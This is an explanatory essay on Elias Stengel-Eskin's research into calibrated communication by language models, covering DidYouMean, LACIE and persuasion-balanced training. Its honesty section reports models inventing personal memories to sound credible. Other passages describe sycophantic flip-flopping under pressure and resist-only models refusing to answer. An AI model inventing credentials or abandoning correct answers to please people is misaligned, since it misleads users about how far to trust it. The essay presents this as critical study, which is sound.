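# Elias Stengel-Eskin on calibrated and trustworthy communication between language models and people

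## Who Stengel-Eskin is and how his work on confidence began

Elias Stengel-Eskin is a computer scientist and assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin. He studies how language models, the programs behind chatbots, communicate with people and with one another. Much of his work is about how a model should convey how likely it is to be right. According to his CV, he earned a degree in cognitive science, with a minor in linguistics, at McGill University in Montréal, and then a doctorate in computer science at Johns Hopkins University, which he finished in 2023 under Benjamin Van Durme. He spent the next two years as a postdoctoral researcher with Mohit Bansal at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) and moved to Austin in August 2025.

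Stengel-Eskin writes on his homepage that he aims to build AI agents that "can intelligently communicate and collaborate with people and each other". An agent here is a model that carries out tasks as well as talking about them. He adds that safe agents must handle uncertainty, ambiguity and underspecification (requests that leave out something the agent needs to know), and he expects the last two to matter more as tasks grow. His interest in ambiguity reflects his training in linguistics. In the abstract of a talk to UNC Linguistics, he complained that language technology has often ignored ambiguity or deliberately removed it.

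The papers can be interpreted as work toward three goals. The first is for a model to express doubt in a way that people read correctly, which is the purpose of LACIE, a training method from 2024. The second is for it to resist pressure but still accept correction, which is the purpose of persuasion-balanced training (PBT). The third is for it to revise its beliefs rationally when it receives new information, which is the subject of two 2024 papers with the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and others.

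There is little evidence of his views outside his papers. The fullest source is the slides for his March 2024 keynote at UncertaiNLP, a workshop on uncertainty in language technology. In that talk, *Confidence-based Rephrasing, Refinement, and Selection*, Stengel-Eskin (2024) advised system builders to "defer to human judgment" when uncertainty is high. In 2025 he gave a talk titled *Communication, Calibration, and Grounding for Collaborative AI Agents* at Duke University and again at Rutgers, where he was a candidate for a post. The title at least lists calibration among the things a collaborative agent needs. His CV also lists a grant of computing time that he led, for "Supervising Calibration for Safe and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Systems", and support from Cisco and the Center for AI Safety for related projects that he led jointly. Researchers write grant titles with funders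 in mind, so these are better evidence of what he works on than of what he believes. A limited search found no interview with him and no transcript of his remarks at UT Austin's *Reimagining Work in the Age of AI Agents* (2026), a public panel on trust and accountability. Nearly all his papers have several authors, and the positions in them belong to the group.

### What calibration means

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Researchers can read the confidence from inside the model as a probability, as in Stengel-Eskin's early work, or ask the model for a figure, which is called verbalized confidence.

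The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i} \frac{n_i}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_i - \text{confidence}_i\bigr|$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of answers in group $i$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and a lower ECE is better. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60% confidence. It gets four of the first five right and two of the other five. The gaps are 10 and 20 percentage points, and the groups are equal in size, so the ECE is the average gap, 0.15. Many papers multiply by 100 and write 15.

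A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the model had given all ten answers 60% confidence, its ECE would be a perfect 0, because six of the ten are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5, because the confidence would not help tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

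Why a system that acts needs calibration is a matter of simple decision theory, which Stengel-Eskin put on his keynote slides. In slightly simplified form, let $p$ be the probability that the system has understood a request, $b$ the benefit of doing the right thing (compared with doing nothing) and $c$ the cost of doing the wrong thing. Acting pays when $pb > (1-p)c$, that is, when

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

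His examples include an assistant that sets up a meeting and a robot whose owner remarks "let's drop it". An unwanted meeting is quick to delete. If its harm $c$ equals the benefit $b$ of a correct action, the assistant can act whenever its confidence is above 50%. If dropping the object does nine times as much harm as a correct action does good, the robot should wait until it is 90% confident. The rule works only if a system that is 90% confident is right nine times out of ten.

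Over-reliance is accepting a model's output when one should have doubted or checked it. In the lecture abstract *Language Models as Epistemic Interfaces*, Dhinga notes that users question systems less as the systems become more capable, which suggests that better models alone will not prevent over-reliance. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the other party seems to want to hear, regardless of what it would otherwise have answered. Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of responses until the preferred one becomes more likely than the other. A common version is direct preference optimization (DPO). The result depends on how the trainers pick the preferred response, so if the people judging the pairs like agreement and a confident tone, the model will learn both.

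### Asking before acting: *Did You Mean...?*

Stengel-Eskin first used a model's confidence in a system much simpler than a modern chatbot, a digital assistant that manages a calendar (*Did You Mean...?*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2023). The user types a request, and a parser, a model that translates language into code, turns it into a short program. The assistant then runs that program, so it does the wrong thing if the translation is wrong.

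An obvious safeguard is to refuse any program in which the parser has low confidence. *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2018) had already used a confidence threshold to handle fewer requests in exchange for higher accuracy. But a threshold also blocks correct programs, and as Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme put it, "an unplugged agent would be very safe but unusable".

The safeguard also depends on the parser's confidence reflecting its accuracy, which the pair had checked first. In *Calibrated Interpretation*, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) measured several parsers on four datasets. Most were fairly well calibrated on requests to digital assistants but badly overconfident when translating questions into SQL, a database query language. The smaller size of the SQL datasets explained little of this. When the researchers cut an assistant dataset down to the size of a SQL one,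 a small parser's ECE rose from 1.27 to 2.40, compared with 7.64 on SQL. *Did You Mean...?* therefore tests the safeguard under favourable conditions, with a task and a parser already known to be well calibrated.

At each step of writing the program, the parser assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, and the highest of these is its confidence at that step. Its confidence in the whole program is the lowest score at any step. For some parsers this works better than averaging the scores, because programs are full of predictable symbols whose high scores hide the one doubtful choice. For BART-large, a widely used model, Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme got an ECE of 6.2 with the minimum and 16.9 with the average.

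Their system, DidYouMean, runs a program immediately when confidence is high. When confidence is low, a second model translates the program back into English, and the assistant asks the user whether that is what they meant. In an example from the keynote, a user asks "Do I have any things that end at EOD on Sat?" The parser's confidence is 0.012, so the assistant asks whether the user wants to know about anything on Saturday that finishes at the end of the day. Answering yes or no is less work than rewording the request, and because the paraphrase comes from the program, it gives the user some idea of what the assistant is about to do. If the user says yes, the assistant can either run the original program or parse the paraphrase, which avoids the typos and odd phrasing in the user's request.

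For the user study, the researchers picked 100 requests on which the parser's confidence was below 0.6, spread evenly over that range, to include plenty of mistakes. Eight workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, took part. Three of them judged each paraphrase, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 79 of the 100. The table compares the results with two simpler systems, one that runs every program and one that refuses any program with confidence below 0.40.

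| System | Programs run | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of those run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 100 | 33 | 67 | 67% |
| Refuse below 0.40 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Ask, then run the original program | 68 | 31 | 37 | 54% |
| Ask, then parse the paraphrase | 68 | 40 | 28 | 41% |

The threshold cuts wrong programs by 76%, from 67 to 16, but discards about half of the right ones. Asking and then parsing the paraphrase cuts wrong programs by 58%. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme also report a 36% gain in usability over the threshold. This is a rise of 36 percentage points in the share of programs run, from 32% to 68%, and it counts wrong programs as well as right ones. A fairer comparison counts them separately. The assistant got 40 requests right and 28 wrong, while the threshold got 16 right and 16 wrong.

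The third row is the most interesting because it isolates what the people contributed. They rejected only 2 of the 33 right programs, but accepted 37 of the 67 wrong ones. Calling this over-reliance would be harsh, because people couldn't catch errors that the paraphrase didn't show. Small differences in a calendar program change what it does, but two different programs often get paraphrases with the same meaning. Much of the final improvement came from parsing the paraphrase again, which raised the number of right programs from 31 to 40 without more help from the user.

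The decision rule above gives a rough test of whether the trade is worthwhile. On these 100 requests, asking and re-parsing is the best of the four options as long as the harm from a wrong action is less than about 1.4 times the benefit of a right one. Beyond that point, refusing all 100 would be better. Asking and re-parsing is probably fine for a calendar. But the paper justifies its strict idea of safety (stopping wrong programs before they run) with the case of robots, whose actions may be irreversible. For robots, a system that still runs 28 wrong programs out of 100 doubtful ones looks far too permissive.

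Some features of the study make the system look worse than it might be in use. The sample contains only doubtful cases, though most everyday requests to this parser are not doubtful. The researchers also counted a program as right only if it matched a reference exactly, so some of the 28 may have been harmless variants. And the workers were judging other people's requests, whereas someone who knows what they wanted might catch more errors. On the other hand, the arithmetic doesn't include the annoyance of being asked, and paid workers may read a paraphrase more carefully than a person in a hurry.

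The paper's summary measure is F1, which combines the share of programs run that are correct with the share of correct programs that are run. DidYouMean scores 0.66 and the threshold 0.49. The paper argues that no other threshold could close the gap, because this one was tuned for the best F1 on the full validation set, the data set aside for such choices. That doesn't quite follow for the 100 hard cases, where running everything scores 0.50, slightly better than the tuned threshold, but DidYouMean leads both by enough that this hardly matters.

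A follow-up tested whether people do better when given a choice. The researchers showed workers up to ten paraphrases of rival programs, each with a confidence score, and told them they were helping a robot called SvenBot that had only recently learned English. The workers picked from the list in 93 of 100 cases. Their picks fixed 5 wrong programs but broke 4 right ones. These mistakes came mostly at medium confidence, where the list held several paraphrases that workers could not tell apart, even though they described different programs.

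Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme also tested whether the model's confidence could guide annotators, the people who write example programs for training. Whenever confidence in a symbol fell below a threshold, a simulated expert who never made mistakes supplied the correct one. A small number of these interventions raised accuracy substantially. The two researchers concede that real annotators might over-rely on the model's list of suggestions.

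The parsers in these studies are now outdated, but the same problem arises with agents that call software tools, because they also turn a request into something a computer will execute. Van Durme and others worked on confidence for such agents in 2025, and *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) cites that work alongside *Calibrated Interpretation*. Results on newer models are mixed. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues estimated confidence by sampling and found that base language models (those without further training as assistants) were remarkably well calibrated about the meaning of their answers. Stephan Rabanser reports in the abstract of a talk at Princeton that 12 frontier models working as agents had become substantially more accurate over 18 months but remained poorly calibrated about their own uncertainty.

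## Training a model to sound as sure as it should

A chatbot's answer contains signals of confidence that a calendar program's output lacks, which is why DidYouMean had to convey the parser's uncertainty in a separate question. "It was Edmund Barton, I read his biography" and "Edmund Barton, maybe?" name the same man, but people are more likely to believe the first. In 2024, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal proposed *LACIE* (Listener-Aware Calibration for Implicit and Explicit confidence), a training method that accounts for this effect. Explicit markers state a confidence ("I'm 80% sure"), while implicit markers include an authoritative tone, extra detail or a personal story.

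Most earlier work on calibration, including Stengel-Eskin's own, compared a model's probability with its accuracy. LACIE instead calibrates the belief of the listener, the person or model that decides whether to accept the answer. This matters because a model with perfectly calibrated probabilities could still mislead listeners by phrasing every answer with the same assurance.

The idea comes from pragmatics, the study of how people interpret language in context. In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described conventions, or maxims, that people generally follow in conversation: be truthful, say as much as the other person needs and no more, be relevant, and be clear. Listeners count on these, so they infer that a speaker who volunteers details knows the subject. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue that people often read a chatbot's text the same way, although the model may have invented the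 details. They blame this partly on training. A base model gets no direct feedback on whether its answers are right, or on how a listener takes them. Human ratings could supply some of that feedback, but earlier research found that raters penalize hedging.

### How the training works

The researchers took 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with known answers. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered each one ten times. The researchers told it to write a sentence or two that reflected how confident it was and why.

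Mistral-7B also served as the listener. It read each response and gave a probability of accepting it. The prompt told it to pretend it knew nothing about the world and judge only the phrasing. The prompt alone didn't work, because the listener accepted most answers it had generated itself. So the researchers deleted the answer from the text, leaving something like "I'm 100% sure that [answer removed] wrote Paradise Lost". They counted a response as accepted if the listener's probability was above the median of 0.66, so about half of the responses passed.

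Each response was now right or wrong, and accepted or rejected. The researchers ranked the four combinations as follows, where $U$ is how good the outcome is:

$$U(\text{right, accepted}) = U(\text{wrong, rejected}) > U(\text{right, rejected}) > U(\text{wrong, accepted})$$

For example, a model might be asked who was the first prime minister of Australia. "I'm very sure that it was Edmund Barton" ranks at the top because it is right and the listener would accept it. "Alfred Deakin, but I'm only guessing" ties with it because, although it is wrong, the listener would know not to rely on it. "Edmund Barton, confidence 25%" ranks lower because it is right but the listener would probably reject it. "It was Alfred Deakin, I know because I read his biography" ranks last because it is wrong and convincing.

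Leaving out the tie, the ranking gives five kinds of pair. The researchers trained the model with DPO on 2,757 pairs of each kind, 13,785 in all. The ranking puts well-judged confidence so far ahead of correctness that, in one kind of pair, a hedged wrong answer ranks above a hedged right one. A fifth of the data can therefore push the model from Barton to Deakin. This probably did little harm, because two of the other kinds push toward the right answer and the results below show no loss of accuracy on the questions the model answered.

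### What the training changed

The table compares Mistral-7B before training, after training on correctness alone, and after LACIE. The AUROC and ECE use the simulated listener's probability of accepting each answer.

| Measure | Before | Correctness alone | LACIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Questions declined | 0.8% | 8.9% | 25.3% |
| Accuracy, all questions | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
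| Accuracy, answered questions | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Truthfulness on TruthfulQA | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

Before training, the listener could hardly tell from the model's phrasing whether its answer was right. Training on correctness alone barely helped, so most of the gain comes from taking the listener into account.

LACIE also taught the model to abstain, although none of the training examples contained an abstention. The model mostly declined questions it was likely to get wrong. The untrained model answered only 33% of them correctly, compared with 62% of the rest. But the trained model still gave up about one right answer for every three questions it declined, which explains most of the fall in overall accuracy.

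TruthfulQA tests a different skill from trivia because its questions invite common misconceptions. Abstaining can explain only part of the improvement there, since "I don't know" counts as uninformative and the informativeness score fell only from 0.99 to 0.90.

Asking a model for a numerical confidence, without further training, comes close to LACIE on some measures. With a prompt that Katherine Tian and colleagues published in 2023, Mistral-7B got an AUROC of 0.73, though with a far worse ECE of 0.36. Llama3-70B, the largest model tested, got an AUROC of 0.69 and an ECE of 0.09 with the same prompt. LACIE reached an AUROC of 0.80 on the base version of Llama3-70B, but on the chat version, which is closer to what people use, it got 0.70 with an ECE of 0.15. The case for LACIE is therefore weaker for a strong chat model that can give a reasonable number when asked, although giving a number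 doesn't stop the rest of the answer from sounding too sure.

The researchers then tested whether the training worked with human readers. They chose 100 trivia questions, half of which the untrained Mistral-7B had answered correctly, and showed five Mechanical Turk workers both models' answers as if they came from a teammate in a trivia game. They excluded items where the worker already knew the answer, which left 79 from the untrained model and 78 from the trained one.

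| | Untrained | LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 76% to 41%, while they accepted nearly as many right answers as before. This is a large effect for a small study. But the instructions told the workers that rejecting a right answer was better than accepting a wrong one, which is the same preference the researchers had trained into the model. People who care more about getting an answer might ignore more of the hedges. The counts also don't separate hedged answers from abstentions, so part of the drop may come from people rejecting responses like "I don't know", which are easy to reject.

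### A verdict or a forecast

LACIE's listener gives a verdict, to accept or reject, and this limits what the model can learn. Suppose the two best outcomes are worth 1, the worst is worth 0, and a right answer that the listener rejects is worth $m$, somewhere in between. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, sounding sure earns $p$ on average, while hedging earns $(1-p) + pm$. Sounding sure pays when

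$$p > \frac{1}{2-m}$$

With $m$ at one half, the cutoff is 67%. DPO learns from pairs and doesn't maximize this average directly, so the calculation only roughly describes the incentive. But it shows that the ranking rewards the model for sounding sure above some cutoff and unsure below it, and not for making 70% sound different from 90%.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) set a more demanding goal. They call a model calibrated if its readers can make calibrated forecasts about questions that matter to their decisions. A doctor who reads a model's case notes, for example, should be able to give the right probability for each possible diagnosis. The training reward is the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gives to the true answer. This is a proper scoring rule, so the expected reward is highest when the reader's forecast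 equals the real probability. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is −0.61 for a forecast of 70%, −0.76 for 90% and −0.69 for 50%. In tests with human and simulated readers, Band and colleagues found that the method made Llama 2 7B much better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, with about the same accuracy.

A forecast lets people apply their own standards. By the decision rule in the previous section, someone booking a meeting might act at 50% confidence and someone operating a robot at 90%. Given a forecast of 70%, the first would act and the second wouldn't, whereas a single verdict can't suit both. Band and colleagues also consider abstention a poor outcome, because it gives the reader no candidate answers to weigh. A doctor, for example, may well prefer "probably A, possibly B or C" to "I don't know".

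Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking may not match what users want in a particular setting. They also acknowledge that favoring false rejections may be wrong where usability matters more than safety, the same trade-off as in *Did You Mean...?*.

### Does expressed doubt reduce over-reliance?

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues list three dangers of over-reliance in the paper's impact statement: people may accept wrong answers automatically, shirk responsibility for high-stakes decisions, and gradually lose the competence to make those decisions themselves. They present calibration as important for combating all three, but their experiment measures only the first.

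There is good evidence that people trust default answers too much. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models*, showed people explanations that GPT-3.5 had written for its answers to multiple-choice questions. On average, people thought the answers were 77% likely to be right, but only about 55% were. The model's internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75, while people reading the explanations reached only 0.59. Matching the wording to the model's confidence narrowed both gaps. Length could also mislead people, who put more trust in the longer versions of the least confident explanations from another model, PaLM2.

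Whether hedging helps depends on where the hedges appear. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes pieces and an AI places them where the person can't see. They showed 210 participants different versions of the AI's messages and asked what they would do next.

| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
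|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% |
| With a description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

When the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to place the hedges, people accepted far fewer wrong moves and nearly as many right ones. When they placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, acceptance fell by 19 points for right moves and only 7 for wrong ones, compared with the description alone. On these moves, the model's uncertainty identified its errors no better than chance. LACIE's result with people looks more like the result from hedges based on the right answers, probably because its model had learned from thousands of trivia questions with known answers. The result may not carry over to fields where the model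 has had no such practice.

The hardest evidence for LACIE's wider argument comes from Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on uncertain words.

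The shading raised agreement with the AI to 73%, compared with 67% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and there was no sign that the increase favoured right answers. The diagram didn't change agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without it, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences.

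Villavicencio and colleagues left the scores uncalibrated to reflect what current systems produce, so the study doesn't show that well-calibrated scores would fail. The displays also differed in their design and their method of estimating uncertainty, so the amount of detail may not be the cause. But the drop in checking is a problem for LACIE's argument about responsibility and competence. People seem to have treated the diagram as a substitute for looking things up. Better calibration could strengthen that habit, because checking an answer is less worthwhile when its stated confidence is reliable. The LACIE study could not have detected this, because its instructions forbade workers to look anything up.

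In ordinary use, hedging appears to have only a small effect. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from real chatbot conversations. The odds that a user asked for evidence or confirmation, rather than carrying on, were about 10% higher after an answer with uncertain wording. This is a correlation, and the logs don't include checking done outside the chat, but it gives little reason to think that a hedge alone makes people investigate.

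Users may be able to learn to correct for a model's miscalibration themselves. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right from its stated confidence, with feedback after each of 50 trials. Those with an overconfident AI improved from 55% to 87% accuracy, about as good as those with a well-calibrated one. On this evidence, a low ECE matters less than a high AUROC, because people can learn to discount overconfidence but can't recover information that the confidence scores don't contain. However, the scores in this experiment were unusually informative, and chatbot users seldom find out straight away whether an answer was right.

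Learning of this kind also requires a hedge to reflect the same level of confidence each time the model uses it. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it. They then averaged this confidence for each hedge, such as "I think" or "it is likely", and checked how well the average predicted the model's confidence when it used the same hedge elsewhere. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 on new questions from the same task but 0.26 on other tasks.

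The models' hedges tended to rank in a similar order across tasks, but much of this came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge. So a user can learn something from whether the model hedges, but not much from which hedge it uses. LACIE's training could sharpen the contrast between sure and unsure, but its ranking does little to encourage a finer range of hedges.

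### The honesty objection

LACIE aims to give listeners accurate beliefs about the answer, but the reasons that persuade them don't have to be true. After training, the model answered a question about the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor with "December", a confidence of 100% and the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh.", which is rude but accurate. A worse problem is that the models, both before and after training, backed up answers with invented memories, such as having read about the event in school. If the answer is right and the invented memory convinces the listener, the response gets the top rank, so training can reward lying.

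This is hard to reconcile with the appeal to Grice, whose maxims include truthfulness. Even if the story works like any other marker of confidence, and appears less often with wrong answers after training, its meaning then depends on which model produced it. Someone who learns to trust such stories from a LACIE model will be easier to fool with a model that produces them regardless of its confidence. Empty claims to authority are already common. Biswas and Lin found wording that invoked research, experts or other outside authority in 32% of the chatbot answers they studied, but a web address in only 1.3%. Their detector was imperfect, but they estimate that the true ratio between the two is still at least ten to one.

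Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that LACIE "does not address the fact that the statements themselves are not true", and they suggest using the same data-collection method to penalize such statements. They also concede that the trained model's habit of stressing how easy a question is may annoy users or put them off, and they leave politeness to future work.

The proposed remedy looks practical for personal stories. A language model never went to school, so a filter could mark down any claim that it did, without checking the answer's facts. Invented details about the subject are harder to catch because someone has to check each one. LACIE's listener can't help with this because it is prompted to accept whatever sounds confident.

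## Training a model to accept correction and resist misinformation

LACIE's listener can accept any answer that sounds confident because it only scores phrasing. The same behavior would be a problem in a real conversation, where users and other models often dispute a model's answers and it has to either keep or change them. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) proposed Persuasion-Balanced Training (PBT) to train models to make that choice.

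In a 2023 experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues, cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), ten models changed 46% of their answers on average when simply asked "are you sure?" Changing an answer merely because someone questioned it is known as flip-flopping. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal argue that training models to stand firm solves only half the problem, because a model that resists all persuasion can't be corrected. They distinguish negative persuasion, which moves a model from a right answer to a wrong one, from positive persuasion, which does the reverse.

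### From arguments to training pairs

The researchers gave trivia questions to two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had them argue. Each model first answered alone, because otherwise the second tended to copy the first. They then took turns, one trying to persuade and the other responding. The researchers generated several versions of each turn by varying the instructions. The persuading model was told to appeal to logic, to emotion or to its own credibility, and the other model was told to stand firm or to defer. Each version started a new branch, so a single question produced a tree of possible conversations. A branch ended when the models agreed or after four turns.

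Each turn $y$ then got a score:

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in c(y)} s(y')$$

Here $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 if the turn gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $c(y)$ is the set of direct replies to it. A turn therefore earns credit for its own answer and for every right answer further down its branch.

In the paper's example, the right answer is Shirley Bassey, but one model proposes Paul McCartney. The reply "I disagree, it's definitely Shirley Bassey" scores 3, with one point for being right and one for each of the two right answers that follow. A reply that accepted McCartney would score 0, because it would be wrong and the agreement would end the branch. The two replies form a training pair that teaches resistance, with the first reply preferred. In other pairs, the preferred reply gives up a wrong answer for a right one, which teaches acceptance.

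Taken literally, the formula can reward a model more for keeping a wrong answer than for accepting a right one. Accepting a right answer ends the branch and earns exactly 1 point, while a reply that keeps the wrong answer can earn a point for every right answer the other model gives afterwards. The four-turn limit leaves little room for this, and the results suggest it did little harm.

Resistance pairs were more common, so the researchers dropped some to balance the data. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred replies and then trained it with DPO, using 3,554 pairs. They used the same data to train Llama-3.1-70B, which is far larger than the models that produced the data. For comparison, they also trained versions on resistance pairs alone and acceptance pairs alone.

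### Results of the training

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B. In the misinformation test, an adversary argued for a false answer over several rounds. In the balanced test, a right answer was challenged with a wrong one in half of the dialogues, and a wrong answer was challenged with a right one in the other half.

| | Untrained | Accept-only | Resist-only | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
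| Misinformation adopted | 60.8% | 85.8% | 15.1% | 22.7% |
| Accuracy before "Are you sure?" | 73.1% | 65.2% | 43.9% | 73.2% |
| Accuracy after "Are you sure?" | 40.1% | 55.7% | 43.5% | 73.4% |
| Balanced test: right answer under attack | 54.5% | 41.7% | 50.7% | 80.4% |
| Balanced test: wrong answer corrected | 61.5% | 66.2% | 13.7% | 68.7% |
| Balanced test: overall | 58.0% | 54.0% | 32.2% | 74.6% |

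A model that always kept its answer would score 50% on the balanced test, as would one that always gave way, so the untrained model's 58% is not much better than having no judgment at all. PBT improved both halves of the test, whereas mere stubbornness would have raised one and lowered the other. Its result here therefore withstands the criticism in *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) that PBT and similar work report resistance and acceptance separately, although a model that simply concedes less will accept fewer corrections as well as less misinformation. The criticism is sound in general. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), Nee, Zhong and Ni found that the small model SmolLM3-3B accepted 100% of correct suggestions, but also 100% of wrong ones.

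The resist-only score of 32% is lower than a model would get by never changing its answer, because some training runs ended with a model that refused to answer questions. This makes PBT look better by comparison than it should. The smaller models give clearer evidence of overcorrection. Resist-only training raised Mistral-7B's score for keeping right answers when challenged from 25% to 65%, but cut its score for accepting corrections from 66% to 22%.

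PBT worked less well on the smaller models. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, PBT raised the rate at which Mistral-7B adopted misinformation from 31% to 55%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rate from 33% to 45%. Averaged over all the misinformation tests, Mistral-7B's rate barely improved, from 44% to 42%. Llama-3.1-8B nearly stopped flip-flopping, but its accuracy before any challenge fell from 62% to 55%.

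The researchers also had the 70B model debate trivia questions with the 8B model, which was not trained with PBT. When neither model had PBT, the team's accuracy was 8.7 points lower if the 70B model answered first, because the model that answers first is also the first to face the other's answer, and the 70B model often gave in. With PBT for the 70B model, average accuracy over both orders rose from 71.7% to about 74%, and most of the difference between the orders disappeared. On commonsense questions, which were not in the training data, the difference shrank from 5.3 points to 0.8. PBT improved accuracy there when the 70B model answered first, but the pair did as well without it when the 8B model answered first.

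### What makes the model change its answer

To find out why a model changes its answer, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to dialogues in which Llama-3.1-8B with PBT had either kept its answer or adopted the other agent's. The regression used six features to predict which it would do: the model's own probability for each of the two answers, how confident each side sounded, how much the untrained model's answers varied, and whether the proposed answer was right. It predicted 96.4% of the decisions correctly. With only the two probabilities, it still predicted 95.9%, and no other feature had a significant effect.

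So the model switches when it finds the other answer more plausible than its own, however confident the other party sounds, which is reassuring given how easily a confident tone sways people. This may also explain the TruthfulQA result, because a small model would choose a popular misconception if it found it more plausible than the truth. The researchers ran this analysis only on the trained 8B model, so it doesn't show how much of this behavior came from PBT.

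The trouble starts when a user is right about something the model finds implausible, such as a recent event, an obscure fact or how things work at the user's own office. Suppose the model considers its answer A 20 times as likely as the user's answer B. The user has just read B in a manual, and would be 50 times as likely to send this message $m$ if B were true as if A were true. By Bayes' rule,

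$$\frac{P(B \mid m)}{P(A \mid m)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(m \mid B)}{P(m \mid A)} = \frac{1}{20} \times 50 = 2.5$$

B is now more likely than A, and the model should switch. A model that considered only the first ratio, its prior view, would keep A. The regression doesn't prove that PBT models do this, because none of its features measured the quality of the argument or the evidence. But the training gave them little incentive to learn the second ratio, because both debaters were language models that couldn't look anything up, and there was no special reason to believe either one.

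Documents pose a similar problem, and Stengel-Eskin has co-written two papers on it. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model whose training data ended in 2022, so its answer is that France has hosted the Summer Olympics twice, while a 2024 document says three times. The method computes the model's probabilities for the next word with and without the document, and shifts the output toward the document by an amount that grows with the disagreement between the two. On questions with deliberately conflicting documents, it raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 48% to 62%. An older method that always makes a large shift reached 78% on those questions, but it lowered accuracy so much elsewhere that it averaged 49% over six datasets, compared with 63% for AdaCAD. AdaCAD gives the document the most weight when it is most surprising, which is the opposite of PBT's tendency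 and works only if the document is right. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) addresses the harder case of documents that contradict one another, some because the question is ambiguous and others because they are wrong. Its method, MADAM-RAG, has agents debate the documents. With Llama3.3-70B, it scored 15.8 points higher on one test than putting all the documents in the prompt, but its best score on the paper's own dataset, which mixes ambiguity with misinformation, was only 34%.

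### Does the balance hold beyond trivia?

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) extended PBT's approach to multiple-choice questions on professional subjects and on safety. Its benchmark, DuET-PD, gives a model three rounds of misleading persuasion if its first answer is right, or three rounds of correction if it is wrong. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B had changed its answer by the end. "Balanced" refers to Holistic DPO, the paper's version of balanced training.

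| | Untrained | Resist-only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: accepted corrections | 98.7% | 14.4% | 89.4% |
| Knowledge: gave up right answers | 96.7% | 6.6% | 73.5% |
| Safety: accepted corrections | 71.7% | 1.2% | 70.3% |
| Safety: gave up right answers | 94.2% | 0.7% | 14.0% |

Balanced training worked well on the safety questions, but on the knowledge questions the model still gave up about three-quarters of its right answers, probably because it knew far less to begin with. After the training, it answered 89% of the safety questions correctly before any persuasion, but only 38% of the knowledge questions. If a model decides by comparing the plausibility of two answers, training can teach it to rely on its knowledge but can't fill the gaps in that knowledge.

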